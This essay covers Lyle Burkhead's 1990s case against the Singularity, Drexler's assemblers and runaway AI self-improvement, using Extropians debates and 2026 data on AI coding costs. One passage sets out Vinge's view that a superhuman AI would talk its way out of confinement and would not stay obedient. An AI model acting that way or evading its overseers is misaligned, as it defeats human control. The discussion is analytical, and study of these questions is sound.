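# Lyle Burkhead's case against the technological singularity and runaway self-improvement

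## What was Burkhead arguing against, and how did he argue?

Lyle Burkhead, a writer in Los Angeles, argued in the 1990s that neither artificial intelligence nor nanotechnology would bring a sudden break in history. Most of his opponents were fellow subscribers to Extropians, a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Many of them expected a "Singularity", the point at which intelligence greater than ours drives progress and we can no longer predict the future. Burkhead spent much of 1996 disputing this on the list. In 1999 he returned to defend Geniebusters, a website where he had made his case at length.

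### The predictions he faced

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the best-known statement of the Singularity in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium (Vinge, 1993). He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that it might come from computers that "wake up", from large networks, from close links between people and machines, or from biology.

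Vinge expected a runaway because intelligence designs new technology, so a greater intelligence would design it faster. It could also design a still greater intelligence, which would need less time again. He credited the core of this argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make. Vinge used evolution to gauge the size of the change. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die, while people can test it in their heads, thousands of times faster. He expected superhuman minds to outpace us by a similar margin, which would make our present models of the world useless for forecasting. The word "singularity" did not have to mean more than that, and Vinge agreed in a 1998 reply to critics that nothing in his version need become infinite.

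The economist Robin Hanson had invited those critics. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that he asked 34 people for comments, received them from 13, and opened the debate to the Extropians list for two weeks in September 1998. He came away frustrated, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge would not elaborate on his opinions about how soon or how fast. This is a little hard on Vinge, who had at least based his date on the steady growth of computer hardware. Burkhead, who was assembling his website at about the same time, disputed the speed of the change.

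Burkhead most directly attacked a prediction by Eric Drexler, the engineer whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) made nanotechnology famous. Drexler proposed the assembler, a molecular machine that builds objects by placing atoms and can also build copies of itself. The change would be sudden because one assembler would soon become very many, and because engineers could design its products beforehand and test the designs on computers, so that a stock of finished designs would be ready on the day the first assembler worked. Drexler called this advance work design-ahead. Burkhead called the whole scenario the Assembler Breakthrough. The foreword to *Engines of Creation* compares the possible effect of nanotechnology with that of replacing sticks and stones with metals and cement, and with that of electricity.

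On the Extropians list, the two predictions combined into an expectation that things would cost nothing. Burkhead (1996), in *SCI and ECON Nanotech*, quoted one member, Dan Clemmensen, who thought an individual would be able to produce everything for "a lavish lifestyle" without trading with anyone, and another, Rich Artym, who thought only feedstock and energy would limit production. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his warnings about AI, put it most bluntly. In November 1996, when a discussion of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) turned to the cost of revival, Yudkowsky answered "Zero", explaining that it would all happen after the Singularity and that "all costs at that point are effectively zero".

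Anders Sandberg, a committed transhumanist, also objected. Sandberg (1996), in *Re: Suspended Animation*, wrote that he hated "this silly meme", saw no better support for the Singularity than for the inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat, and asked for a well-researched paper if anyone had one. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, replied the same day that he had only been trying to close an unnecessary thread. He held that reviving frozen people was a job for minds smarter than ours, and that the task now was to get such minds built. He did not take back the remark about costs, and three years later he still found it plausible that the labour of AIs would cost humans nothing.

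### Geniebusters

A few hours before Sandberg's outburst, Burkhead (1996) had stated his intentions in *THIS IS NOT PHILOSOPHY!*, a message about leaving the list. He believed he could show that AI was "an illusion" and molecular manufacturing was "nonsense", and could prove that there would be no Singularity. He still had to construct the formal argument, a task he likened to proving Gödel's theorems. He thought a mailing list was the wrong place for it, because its messages were like letters to the editor, and presenting an argument of many steps that way was "like trying to hold water in a sieve".

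Burkhead began turning his notes into a website in the summer of 1998. He later recalled discussing the project with Chris Peterson of the Foresight Institute, which she and Drexler had founded to promote nanotechnology. By his account, she suggested linking the site to CritSuite, a program that let readers attach comments to web pages, before she knew what he was going to write. The site was online by March 1999. The description of its text here relies entirely on passages that Burkhead and his critics quoted or described.

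Burkhead's site had 28 numbered sections. On the home page, he printed the Drexler statements he was attacking in bright red and said he had no quarrel with the science. He wrote that control over individual atoms "will certainly exist", and his target was the belief system that had grown up around it. Sections 1 to 7, as Burkhead (1999) described them in *Re: Geniebusters*, address whether there will be an Assembler Breakthrough. Sections 8 to 14 return to that question while adding new topics. Sections 15 to 21 deal with AI, including the idea that machines equal to humans could improve themselves beyond human level. Section 27 explains why he thought nanotechnology would not transform manufacturing, and in section 28 he forecast that it would arrive gradually, "over a period of decades", as one technology among many. Mark Gubrud, in *Drexler Debunked?*, a review published by the Foresight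 Institute, reported that the site also carried Holocaust denial and racist material.

Burkhead's critique of nanotechnology needed seven sections on AI because somebody has to design and program what the assemblers make. If a machine did that work too, for free, its owner would only have to wish for things. Burkhead called such a machine a genie, which explains the site's name, and in April 1999 he defined the genie hypothesis as the claim that AI systems of at least human intelligence "will work for us for free". He took the term from Drexler, who had used "genie machine" in *Engines* for an advanced AI system in charge of enough energy, materials and assemblers. In *Re: No Singularity?*, David Blenkinsop (1999) objected that Drexler had made the comparison in passing, in quotation marks, in a paragraph that ended with a warning. He said that building a website on it was like hearing a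 teacher compare a triangle to a corner of construction paper, and then writing an essay to show that triangles are not construction paper.

Burkhead's main target was Drexler. Readers have to piece together his case against the Singularity from the AI sections and the posts he wrote in 1999 to defend them. This matters for judging the case, because his critics often complained that he had picked the easier opponent. Yudkowsky told him he was stamping on the spot where a dead horse used to lie. Billy Brown (1999), in *RE: No Singularity?*, wrote that the site mostly argued against a "nano-Santa Claus viewpoint" that few on the list held. Brown expected something like the computer revolution, with fast exponential improvement but no instant paradise, and nothing on the site changed his mind.

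Burkhead answered the charge of attacking a straw man by pointing out that Drexler, in an introduction to the web edition of *Engines* published only a couple of years earlier, had said he would change little of its substance. Hanson agreed that the Santa Claus view was fair game, because he thought most readers naturally took it from the book and Drexler had not disavowed it clearly enough in print. The posts of 1996 support Hanson, since Clemmensen, Artym and Yudkowsky had all written something close to that view. Still, by 1999 Burkhead could observe that no one on the list was willing to defend the Breakthrough as Drexler described it, and he proposed to regard the question as settled. But showing that change will not be instantaneous does not refute Brown, who expected fast exponential change.

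Burkhead had once believed in AI himself. In *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Burkhead (1999) wrote that reading Yudkowsky's website that April gave him déjà vu, as if he were looking at his own notebooks from a decade before. He had picked up the word "Singularity" after a 1988 seminar with the psychedelic writer Terence McKenna at Esalen, in California. He then planned a corporation called Recursive Systems, a network of schools and businesses with something of a religion about it, which would make money in order to create the Singularity. Nothing came of the plan, mainly, he thought, because he was uncomfortable with "the messianic pretensions involved". That discomfort was a reason not to lead such a movement, but it doesn't show that the movement's prediction is false, which he argues separately. His past belief does help explain his tone, which is often that of a man talking to his younger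 self. He told Yudkowsky he would not be surprised if, ten years on, Yudkowsky wrote a Geniebusters of his own.

### Calibration

Burkhead cared more about his method than about his conclusions. *Geniebusters* (Burkhead, 1999) lists the issues between him and his critics, with the validity of the method first, the truth of the conclusions second, and his own competence last ("Maybe I'm an idiot"). He wanted a general procedure that would turn questions about future technology into matters of proof. His procedure, which he called calibration, was to judge an imagined technology by comparing it with an existing system of similar complexity.

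His post of September 1996 on Clemmensen and Artym shows how he argued. He first looked for things that already do part of what they promised, such as a termite colony building its mound, an orange tree growing an orange, or bacteria cleaning water in a purification plant. Each of these does only one job, and the promised system was supposed to do every job, so he changed the comparison to an entomologist trying to create termites that could be reprogrammed to put up any building to specification. He asked how much the entomologist would have to know about termites, their genome and their society, and how long the work would take. Whatever the answer, he wrote, the nanotechnologist will need about as long, because a swarm of tiny builders needs instructions comparable to a termite's genome and an organisation as complex as a termite colony. He called the two tasks "isomorphic", a mathematical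 term for structures that match part for part.

The nanotechnologist's task is longer than the entomologist's. The entomologist starts with working termites, while Drexler's engineers must first invent a new kind of replicating machine and all its atomic parts from scratch. Finally, Burkhead suggested imagining a computer program that simulates the whole system, including every atom. He held that the real system must be at least as complex as the simulation. That does not follow, because a program that simulates a falling drop of water has to compute physics that happens on its own in the real drop. The program may run to thousands of lines, although nobody had to design the drop.

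He argued the same way about AI. In 1996, a list member worried that intelligent machines would escape our control and destroy us. Burkhead (1996) replied in *Transforming Ourselves* that we already live among powerful artificial entities, namely governments and corporations. He wrote that Sun Microsystems, then a leading computer maker, was "way more intelligent and powerful than I am", and that he did not feel threatened by it.

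Sandberg thought the list badly needed this kind of discipline. In March 1999, in a passage that Brown quoted, he wrote that discussions of "Powers", the list's word for superhuman minds, lacked calibration. He argued that technology does not necessarily jump, that economics always plays a part, and that if one group has a technology, others are probably close behind. He thought of writing something like Geniebusters about brains and uploading minds to computers. Sandberg praised Burkhead for checking ideas against reality, and one can share that praise without accepting any particular comparison Burkhead made.

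Brown made that distinction himself. He agreed with what he took to be the main thesis, that inventing nanotechnology does not by itself lead to genie machines and the end of economics, and he thought comparison with real technologies was the right way to make projections. But Brown (1999) wrote in *Geniebusters* that the comparisons must involve systems "that actually have similar properties". He added that judging this requires understanding both fields, which no single person can do for every proposal. Brown thought two of Burkhead's comparisons failed this test. One was between a general-purpose nanofactory and an industrial nation. The other was between human employees and the software that replaces them, because Burkhead expected the software to demand a salary.

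Burkhead replied that the comparison with a nation was meant only to establish how complex a system must be if it can make anything, including copies of itself. This is a fair answer, because two systems can differ in many ways and still be equally complex. But he also wanted to draw conclusions about time and money, and complexity alone doesn't support those. A computer owned by another list member, Darin Sunley, is a good counterexample. He had paid about $900 for it, with a 450-megahertz Pentium II processor, while his father had paid about $2,000 in the late 1980s for a far simpler 20-megahertz machine. Complexity can rise while cost falls because engineers reuse existing components and copying a program costs almost nothing. Brown's condition also weakens the Sun Microsystems example. A corporation is made of people, who think at human speed and have to live in the same world as everyone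 else, and these may be the properties that make corporations tolerable to live with.

Gubrud made a simpler complaint, that Burkhead "never calculates a number". He found interesting points and some real technical difficulties on the site, but said Burkhead didn't try to show that the difficulties would be fatal or address the calculations in *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book. In the termite example, too, Burkhead writes "Whatever the answer is" instead of giving an estimate. Without one, the argument shows only that nanotechnology is at least as hard as another project of unknown difficulty.

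Burkhead expected readers to work out the results for themselves. When Yudkowsky, who admitted to having "swooped through" two sections, complained that the arguments were jumbled together, Burkhead replied by quoting section 7. It described his site, Geniebusters, as "like a topology book", to be read with pencil and paper by someone prepared to prove some theorems, and said that it made sense only as a whole. Later that year he compared his point to Newton's third law, under which anyone can exert any amount of force, but an equal and opposite force will always accompany it. A structural claim like this needs no estimates. But the site's home page also stated that nanotechnology "will progress at the same rate as technology in general", which is a claim about speed that readers cannot prove without numbers.

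## Would intelligent machines work for free and outgrow the economy?

Burkhead made his fullest case against genies, intelligent machines that would design everything for free, on 13 April 1999, the day after Yudkowsky accused him of attacking a straw man. He replied with a long passage from Geniebusters and asked Yudkowsky which part he disagreed with. In it, he calls moving atoms one by one "a red herring". He thought the genies made Drexler's future dizzying, and wrote that without them molecular manufacturing "is just agribusiness".

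### Program the robots or pay them

His example was a skyscraper that robots put up for free. He didn't number his premises, but they come to this:

1. Putting up a skyscraper takes many decisions that call for human judgment.
2. Either people program the robots to carry out those decisions, or the robots make the decisions themselves.
3. If people program the robots, the programming is labour, and it has a cost.
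4. If the robots decide for themselves, they are agents, with intelligence at least equal to ours.
5. An agent won't work for you unless you pay it or motivate it in some other way.
6. So a skyscraper always costs somebody's effort, and there are no Genies.

Burkhead called this "a logical point, not a technical point". He did not deny that AI would exist, or that tiny machines could build something as large as a skyscraper. But he thought a team of robots able to build one unaided would be indistinguishable from a building contractor, and that we would have to deal with it as we do with contractors.

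He supports premise 5 with a story. He wants to pump oil out of Saudi Arabia through a tunnel that starts in his back yard. No individual could dig it, so he imagines having the Exxon Corporation at his command. He hands the chief executive a specification and tells him to have the pipeline finished in five years, and the man nods obediently. The executives meet that afternoon, retrain their staff, hire subcontractors who drop whatever else they were doing, and finish on schedule. Burkhead asks whether the reader sees anything implausible in this. He then retells the story with an Exxon whose employees are the size of mites, each with the same abilities, tools and computers as a matching employee of the real company. He gives its chief executive the same order. He asks why this Exxon would obey him when the real one wouldn't, and whether it would help if the employees were smaller still.

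Burkhead's mites would not build the pipeline for free, and the story is a good reply to anyone who expects small machines to be obedient because they are small. But Burkhead stipulates that the mites are "clones" of Exxon and its subcontractors, so they presumably want what Exxon's people want and refuse for the same reasons. A machine that engineers design from scratch need not want any of those things. Premise 5 also allows an exception, since Burkhead wrote that the machines will not be at our command "unless you pay them, or find some other way to motivate them". An engineer who builds a machine that wants to finish the pipeline has found another way to motivate it, so the premise remains true even though the owner pays no wages.

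Burkhead had narrowed the claim before Brown objected to it. In a post of 8 April, he said that he expected salary demands only from software that replaces people "who make unsupervised decisions requiring human judgment". He said that many other employees are "for all practical purposes, automatons", and that machines can and regularly do replace them. He insisted only that automation will always exist within a larger realm that is not automated, and that there will always be a boundary between agents and automatons.

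This concession is sensible but large, because the economic consequences depend on how far the boundary moves, and Burkhead gave no way of telling where it would stop. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that automation would take over "higher and higher level jobs", leaving the truly productive work to a steadily smaller fraction of humanity. Burkhead's boundary would exist at every stage of that process, even when hardly anyone was left on the human side of it.

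### Would they want wages, and how high?

Brown thought the claim about salaries had no support. AI researchers had often written programs with no inner life for jobs that people once thought required one, and he expected them to keep doing so, especially in manufacturing. Chess is an example. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion less than two years earlier, and IBM did not have to pay it. If Brown was right, Burkhead's division leaves out programs that make good decisions but want nothing for themselves.

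Yudkowsky answered the post of 13 April line by line, and another list member, Michael Lorrey, quoted his answers. In them, Yudkowsky held that "our selfishness is quite independent of our intelligence", and that what an AI wants is a technical question about how its designers build its goals. He said Burkhead was "just playing with tautologies" if he meant a logical point. That seems right, because anyone can define an agent as a thing that has to be paid or motivated, but we can't use that definition to work out which machines are agents. Lorrey added that people ask for pay because of how our motives evolved, and that an AI has no children to house.

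Yudkowsky also attacked premise 3. He agreed that programming takes labour, but said that once somebody has done it, "you can build ten million skyscrapers as easy - or as hard - as one". He said that by Burkhead's reasoning, nobody could have the Netscape browser on their desk, because it had taken a whole company to produce. The same reasoning would rule out the Industrial Revolution. Burkhead could correctly answer that the browser did take labour to produce, but the labour per copy was close to nothing.

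If the machines do insist on wages, the wages might still be low. Darin Sunley (1998) argued that software agents that write programs are "neither rare nor particularly expensive" once somebody has created the first, because anyone can copy them like any other software and run as many as they want. His post is dated April 1998 but is in the list's archive for April 1999. The later date must be right, since Burkhead only began building the site in the summer of 1998.

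Peter McCluskey turned this into an argument about prices. He was wary of Burkhead's appeal to intuition in the Exxon story, because a decade earlier he would have found it implausible that search engines, mailing lists or his favourite operating system would be free. McCluskey read Drexler as assuming that, given enough computing power, somebody would probably release an AI as open source. Copying it would then cost almost nothing. If supply and demand set the price of intelligence, that price should fall to roughly the cost of the processor, memory and disk the AI runs on.

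To use invented figures, suppose a program does the work of an engineer who earns $60 an hour, and runs on a $20,000 computer that lasts four years and uses $1,000 of electricity a year. The computer costs $6,000 a year, or about 68 cents an hour if it works all 8,760 hours. Competing owners will undercut one another from $30 an hour to $20, then to $5, and on down towards 68 cents. Even if the program cost $1 billion to develop, spreading that over a million copies, each running for four years, adds only about three cents an hour.

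None of this depends on whether the program has desires. Lorrey pointed out that an AI that did ask for pay could calculate its cost of living in kilowatt-hours and computer depreciation, and that a large supply of such AIs would drive down the price of their work. So even if premise 5 is true, a skyscraper could still be very cheap to design. The price does not reach zero, contrary to what Yudkowsky said in 1996, because somebody has to buy the computers. It also falls only if there is competition. A company that owns the only copy of a program can charge what the work is worth to the customer, however little the hardware costs, so the licensing agreements that Sunley dismissed as irrelevant can affect the price.

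Burkhead's argument also doesn't apply to Vinge, who wrote that a machine far more intelligent than us would not be our tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He thought confinement impractical, and asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He also doubted that built-in rules would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody could give an AI orders after a certain point, though for technical reasons. Burkhead's two most ambitious opponents therefore shared his doubts about obedient genies, at least for the most intelligent machines. They feared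 or hoped for machines that would ignore human orders and pursue their own projects.

### The price of AI labour in 2026

People can now check some of this against actual costs. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), published in September 2026, describes how GitHub, the Microsoft-owned host for software projects, rebuilt the program that runs its AI coding assistant. AI agents translated the program into the programming language Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. By Stephen Toub's own accounting, reported in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the work cost around $120,000 in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, and took roughly three weeks of his time. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

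That is about 15 cents a line. Anthropic, which sells such agents and so has an interest in the comparison, puts the old cost of moving a million lines of code at $3 million to $4 million in engineers' time, or three to four dollars a line. The token price covers the developer's research and profit as well as the hardware, so it doesn't test McCluskey's prediction exactly, but the price has moved in the direction he expected. For this kind of job, Yudkowsky seems to have been right when he predicted in April 1999 that even a "coder drone", unable to act as architect or foreman, would beat an average programmer "dollar for dollar".

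Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, reports that Toub's teammates built the connections to other programming languages and reviewed the work, which corrects the popular version of the GitHub story, in which one engineer did everything with his agents. He also points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. The agents must therefore have settled many details without supervision, and they did it without a salary, which is hard to reconcile with premise 5.

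Burkhead could fairly reply that people had already made the important decisions. Engineer's Codex explains that a rewrite suits AI agents because the old program serves as the specification, and engineers can check the new one against it. Starting a new product is harder because somebody has to decide how it should feel to use and whether a given part needs to exist, and a team often learns the answers only by trial and error. Burkhead similarly argues that no skyscraper would ever be free, because somebody, human or robot, always has to concentrate on getting it built.

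Studies of many firms show the same limit. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Work that AI didn't speed up could explain the gap. For example, if a team that spent 36% of its time writing code now writes it 2.8 times as fast and does everything else at the old speed, it will release about 30% more software.

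In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. The firms had adopted AI tools at different dates, so the study could compare early adopters with later ones. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output or employment. With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued more broadly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

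These findings support Burkhead's picture of automation inside a larger realm of human judgment, but only for the tools that firms have now. He needed the stronger claim that some human stage will always remain to hold everything else back. Code review does not look like a permanent stage, because it is itself work on text that a computer can read.

### The box as a society

Burkhead made a separate argument about the genie machine, a box that can make anything, including copies of itself. The box must contain the equivalent of every mine, workshop and design office that now contributes to making things, so he wrote that it "will amount to the same thing as an industrial economy". An engineer can't design an economy in advance and switch it on. He also thought the box would not leap ahead of the economy outside, because the two are the same sort of thing.

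Brown replied that complexity depends on how a machine works. An industrial civilisation spends most of its effort coping with "the vagaries of the physical world". The owner of a magical device that materialised objects would only have to design them, which is several orders of magnitude simpler. Brown placed nanotechnology somewhere in between, and compared a general-purpose fabricator, working in a sealed chamber under human supervision, to one automated factory. Software could translate a design into orders for placing atoms, much as a compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. On those assumptions, the system needed to make "anything" shrinks from a large nation to a small one, "or perhaps a large city".

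Burkhead asked where the sealed chamber comes from. He said another factory makes it, a contractor puts up the building around it, and both use machines from still other factories, so "you can't get away from the whole ecology of factories". Brown found this "a bit silly". He agreed that we would still need contractors and distribution, and was not promising full automation, but he thought we could do without "a hundred thousand different models of machinery", since the fabricator that makes small electric motors could just as easily make can openers or light bulbs. He expected biological materials, and objects with parts on the scale of atoms, to be much harder.

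Burkhead conceded a good deal between these two exchanges. He wrote that he did not necessarily disagree about the city. He went further, saying that if "anything" means anything in "a pre-defined set of products of moderate size", the system would not even need a city and could be completely automated, like a programmable machine tool. He called the box a society only if it could make literally anything. He invited anyone who thought a less general system could produce the Breakthrough to prove it.

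Nobody on the list seems to have offered the proof he invited, but his critics don't need to prove that much. A machine limited to a fixed list of products could still make most of what people buy, and could also copy itself. A bacterium copies itself without being anything like an industrial economy, so self-copying alone does not require a society. A self-copying machine with a few thousand useful products on its list would fall well short of Drexler's universal assembler but might still upend manufacturing.

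In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over the related question of whether a single project could outgrow the rest of the world. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that improves a set of tools, uses them to make better tools, and keeps the results to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart's team worked for years on tools for building better tools, and in 1968 it gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that it fell short because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that the outcome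 depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement, and that this is why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

Even if Hanson is right about single projects, the economy as a whole could speed up. Some researchers now expect an "industrial explosion", in which AI first directs human workers more productively, then runs robots that build more robots and factories, and eventually makes the machines smaller and faster. They accept Burkhead's point about complexity, since their robots must be able to make all the machines in a modern economy, but they deny that it limits the speed of growth. American manufacturers produce goods worth about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year, so if all of that output went into new factories, the stock could double in roughly two years, or perhaps one with better management. Real economies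 grow far more slowly because they use only a small share of their capital to make more capital, and because factories need human operators, whose numbers can't double in a year. The researchers estimate the upper limit on speed from biology, which Burkhead also drew on with his termites. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days.

So the comparison with a society, which was supposed to rule out a sudden change, is compatible with a very fast one. Burkhead could still dispute whether the human operators will drop out. The estimate of a year or two assumes that robots can do every physical job in the economy, including repairing one another, and that AI can manage them all. If people have to keep doing even a small part of the work, and machines can't substitute for it, that part will limit the pace, much as code review now does for software.

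## Why did he doubt that AI would improve itself at a runaway pace?

A program can rewrite its own code without waiting for factories, so Burkhead needed a separate answer to the idea of runaway self-improvement in AI. Yudkowsky was planning such a program, which he called Elisson. In *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a half-finished guide to building programs of this kind. He called such a program a seed AI, and wrote in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* that it "can understand and rewrite its own source code". It is meant to start recursive self-improvement, in which a program improves its own design and each improvement helps it find the next.

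The two men argued about the plan on 4 and 5 April 1999. Burkhead quoted a sentence from Yudkowsky's website about letting "runaway positive feedback" produce something transhuman, and wrote that he generally agreed with it, which fits his earlier hope of creating the Singularity himself through Recursive Systems. But he objected to the word "runaway", and he thought the feedback belonged in people.

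### Feedback at its own pace

Burkhead wrote that the process "will proceed at its own pace, whatever that is". That phrase alone does not rule out any speed, because a program that doubled its abilities every week would also be proceeding at its own pace. His prediction on the site that nanotechnology would advance at the same pace as technology in general makes the phrase somewhat more specific. In section 28, he described redesigned cells that would repair the body without requiring "AI programs writing better AI programs". He evidently thought the benefits he cared about would arrive without that kind of self-improvement.

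Yudkowsky replied that the feedback did have to be runaway, because otherwise even human equivalence would take "eight centuries of programming". This is a reason to hope for runaway feedback, but not evidence that it would happen. If the feedback were weak, his premise would only imply that human-level AI was centuries away. The premise also looks wrong now, because developers took less than three decades to get from the programs of 1999 to models that prove new theorems, and people did the research for nearly all of that time.

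Burkhead also called the claim that computing power keeps doubling "at most a half-truth." The number of transistors on a chip and the clock speed were doubling, but he saw no reason to conclude that intelligence was doubling too. Yudkowsky did not dispute this. He quoted his own website, which said that how to use all that computing power was probably the most intelligent question people asked him about the Singularity. His design for a seed AI was supposed to solve that problem.

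Burkhead was right that the inference fails, but computing power has mattered more than his remark suggests. Language models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computation to train them, although each doubling produces only a modest gain. Neither man expected so much of the progress to come from added computation.

Burkhead preferred improving human minds, which transhumanists call intelligence amplification, or IA. "The seed is within us", he wrote. He was arranging his surroundings to encourage positive feedback in his own mind and body, and hoped it would lead to "clear thought and perfect health". Yudkowsky thought IA took too long, and that any major enhancement would basically have to start in infancy. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, because a person can learn better habits of thought but can't copy his brain, run it faster or edit its wiring. The parts he can't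 change soon limit how much he can improve. Burkhead could accept that and still doubt that a machine could easily improve its own parts.

### Writing a program that codes

In section 18 of Geniebusters, Burkhead asked how hard it would be to write a program that works as a coder. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted, he wanted an answer based on "the realities of writing software", and asked whether such a program would be more or less complex than Windows 2000, Microsoft's forthcoming operating system. He also asked whether anyone was working on such a program. This was another sensible use of calibration, since thousands of people worked on Windows 2000 for years.

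Yudkowsky referred Burkhead to *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He thought section 19 missed the point by concentrating on coders of human ability, and he wanted to ask instead about "incredibly fast but blazingly stupid coding", or about coding far beyond ours. He argued that an AI would be "native" to code in a way no human can be, so it would do most of its programming almost by reflex and need conscious thought for only a tiny fraction. He expected even his "coder drone" to be able to outprogram the entire human race.

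The comparison with Windows 2000 turned out to be misleading, for a reason neither of them raised. To make today's coding models, developers wrote comparatively small programs that adjust billions of numbers until a model predicts text well, then trained the model further on tasks such as coding. They did not write the model itself line by line, so an estimate based on Windows 2000 would have greatly overstated the programming labour. Burkhead could reply that the labour went into the training data, which includes code that millions of people wrote over decades. But those people had already written the code for other reasons, so the developers did not have to wait for it.

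AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, which answers his question about whether anyone was working on such a project. It can also improve large programs. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a system in which AI agents repeatedly revise a whole codebase of hundreds of files and tens of thousands of lines, while earlier work of this kind had handled pieces only hundreds of lines long. A seed AI has to improve its own ability to improve programs, but these agents worked on solvers for logic problems, and a better solver does not make the agents better at revising code.

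Section 21 dealt with this step, which Sunley called "bootstrapping intelligences". Sunley objected that intelligence does not necessarily go with complexity, and that there was no reason at all to think the human brain is the simplest system with our level of intelligence. If he is right, an AI that reached human level might become more intelligent without becoming more complex. Evolution had to build brains that grow from a single cell and run on food, but an engineer can ignore both requirements. Sunley's objection shows that there may be room for improvement, but not how much effort a human-level AI would need to find the better design. The argument about a runaway depends on that effort.

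### What makes feedback run away

A toy model, which is not Burkhead's, separates the two views. Suppose a program's first round of self-improvement raises its ability by one unit, and every later round yields *r* times the gain of the round before. After *n* rounds the total gain is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*), for any *r* other than 1.

If *r* is 0.5, the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their total never exceeds 2. If *r* is 1, the total after ten rounds is 10. If *r* is 1.5, it is about 113. In all three cases each improvement helps produce the next, so Burkhead was right that positive feedback need not lead to runaway growth.

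The length of each round also matters. Ten rounds take a century at ten years each, but less than a year at a month each. A slow enough process with *r* above 1 could look like ordinary technological progress for a long time.

Yudkowsky had used much the same reasoning in a September 1998 debate with Hanson, arguing that each increment of intelligence either yields enough extra efficiency to sustain the reaction or doesn't. He therefore expected "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow progress only where people intervened or added computing power. Hanson gave reasons to think that *r* is usually low. People try the easy, big improvements first, so the rest are harder, which offsets the advantage of being smarter. He also argued, as he later would about Engelbart, that most progress comes from many small improvements by many people.

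Yudkowsky answered that human history is a poor guide because in it one thing has always improved another, as evolution improved people, while a seed AI would improve itself. A critic also reminded him of Douglas Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, a program Yudkowsky admired and had cited as a big win. Lenat had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and that progress now depended on collecting small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that Lenat was wrong, and pointed to the poor results of Cyc, Lenat's project to collect them. But one project's failure is weak evidence that large discoveries remain, and Yudkowsky had no working seed AI to show.

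Fifteen years later, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the matter as an open problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He called the unknown quantity the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability an AI gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. While *k* was below 1, every adjustment made the reaction rise and then level off. Once *k* reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes, and only because a few neutrons emerge late was it this slow. If the neutrons that emerge at once had been enough to give the same *k*, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

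Yudkowsky said he did not mean this as an argument by analogy, and he set out a case for each range of *k*:

- **Below 1, a fizzle.** For many problems in computer science, each further step in performance takes several times as much computation as the one before. An AI that reinvests its work on such terms soon gains almost nothing.
- **Slightly above 1, a combustion.** The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially, and AIs would join it as workers. He attributed this view to Hanson, who expected the economy to end up doubling every month to every year.
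- **Well above 1, an explosion.** Evolution did not need ever longer periods to produce more intelligent human ancestors. People have also never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, as an AI could.

Burkhead forecast an ordinary pace, which is slower than even the middle case. He gave no estimate of the returns, and the posts don't explain why they should be that low. Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution is also thin, and he called his own summary of it "incredibly oversimplified".

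### Has it started?

In March 1999 Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a seed AI to "transcend" (far surpass human intelligence), and 2006 as the most optimistic date for Elisson. Burkhead told him and another list member that they were as far out of touch with reality as the Scientologists. That September Yudkowsky said 2020 was his estimate for other researchers working without him, and that he would like to have it done by 2005. In *The Plan to Singularity* he proposed 2010 as a target, but said it was not the most likely date.

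All of these dates passed without a seed AI. That counts against Yudkowsky's forecasting, but it is weak evidence about *r*, because the process had not begun. In 2020, no AI could do much of an AI researcher's job.

In 2026 some of them can, and researchers have begun to look for the effects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied progress at Anthropic and found that it had roughly doubled in speed. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's training computation had not been growing any faster than before, and that METR guessed most of the speed-up came from AI.

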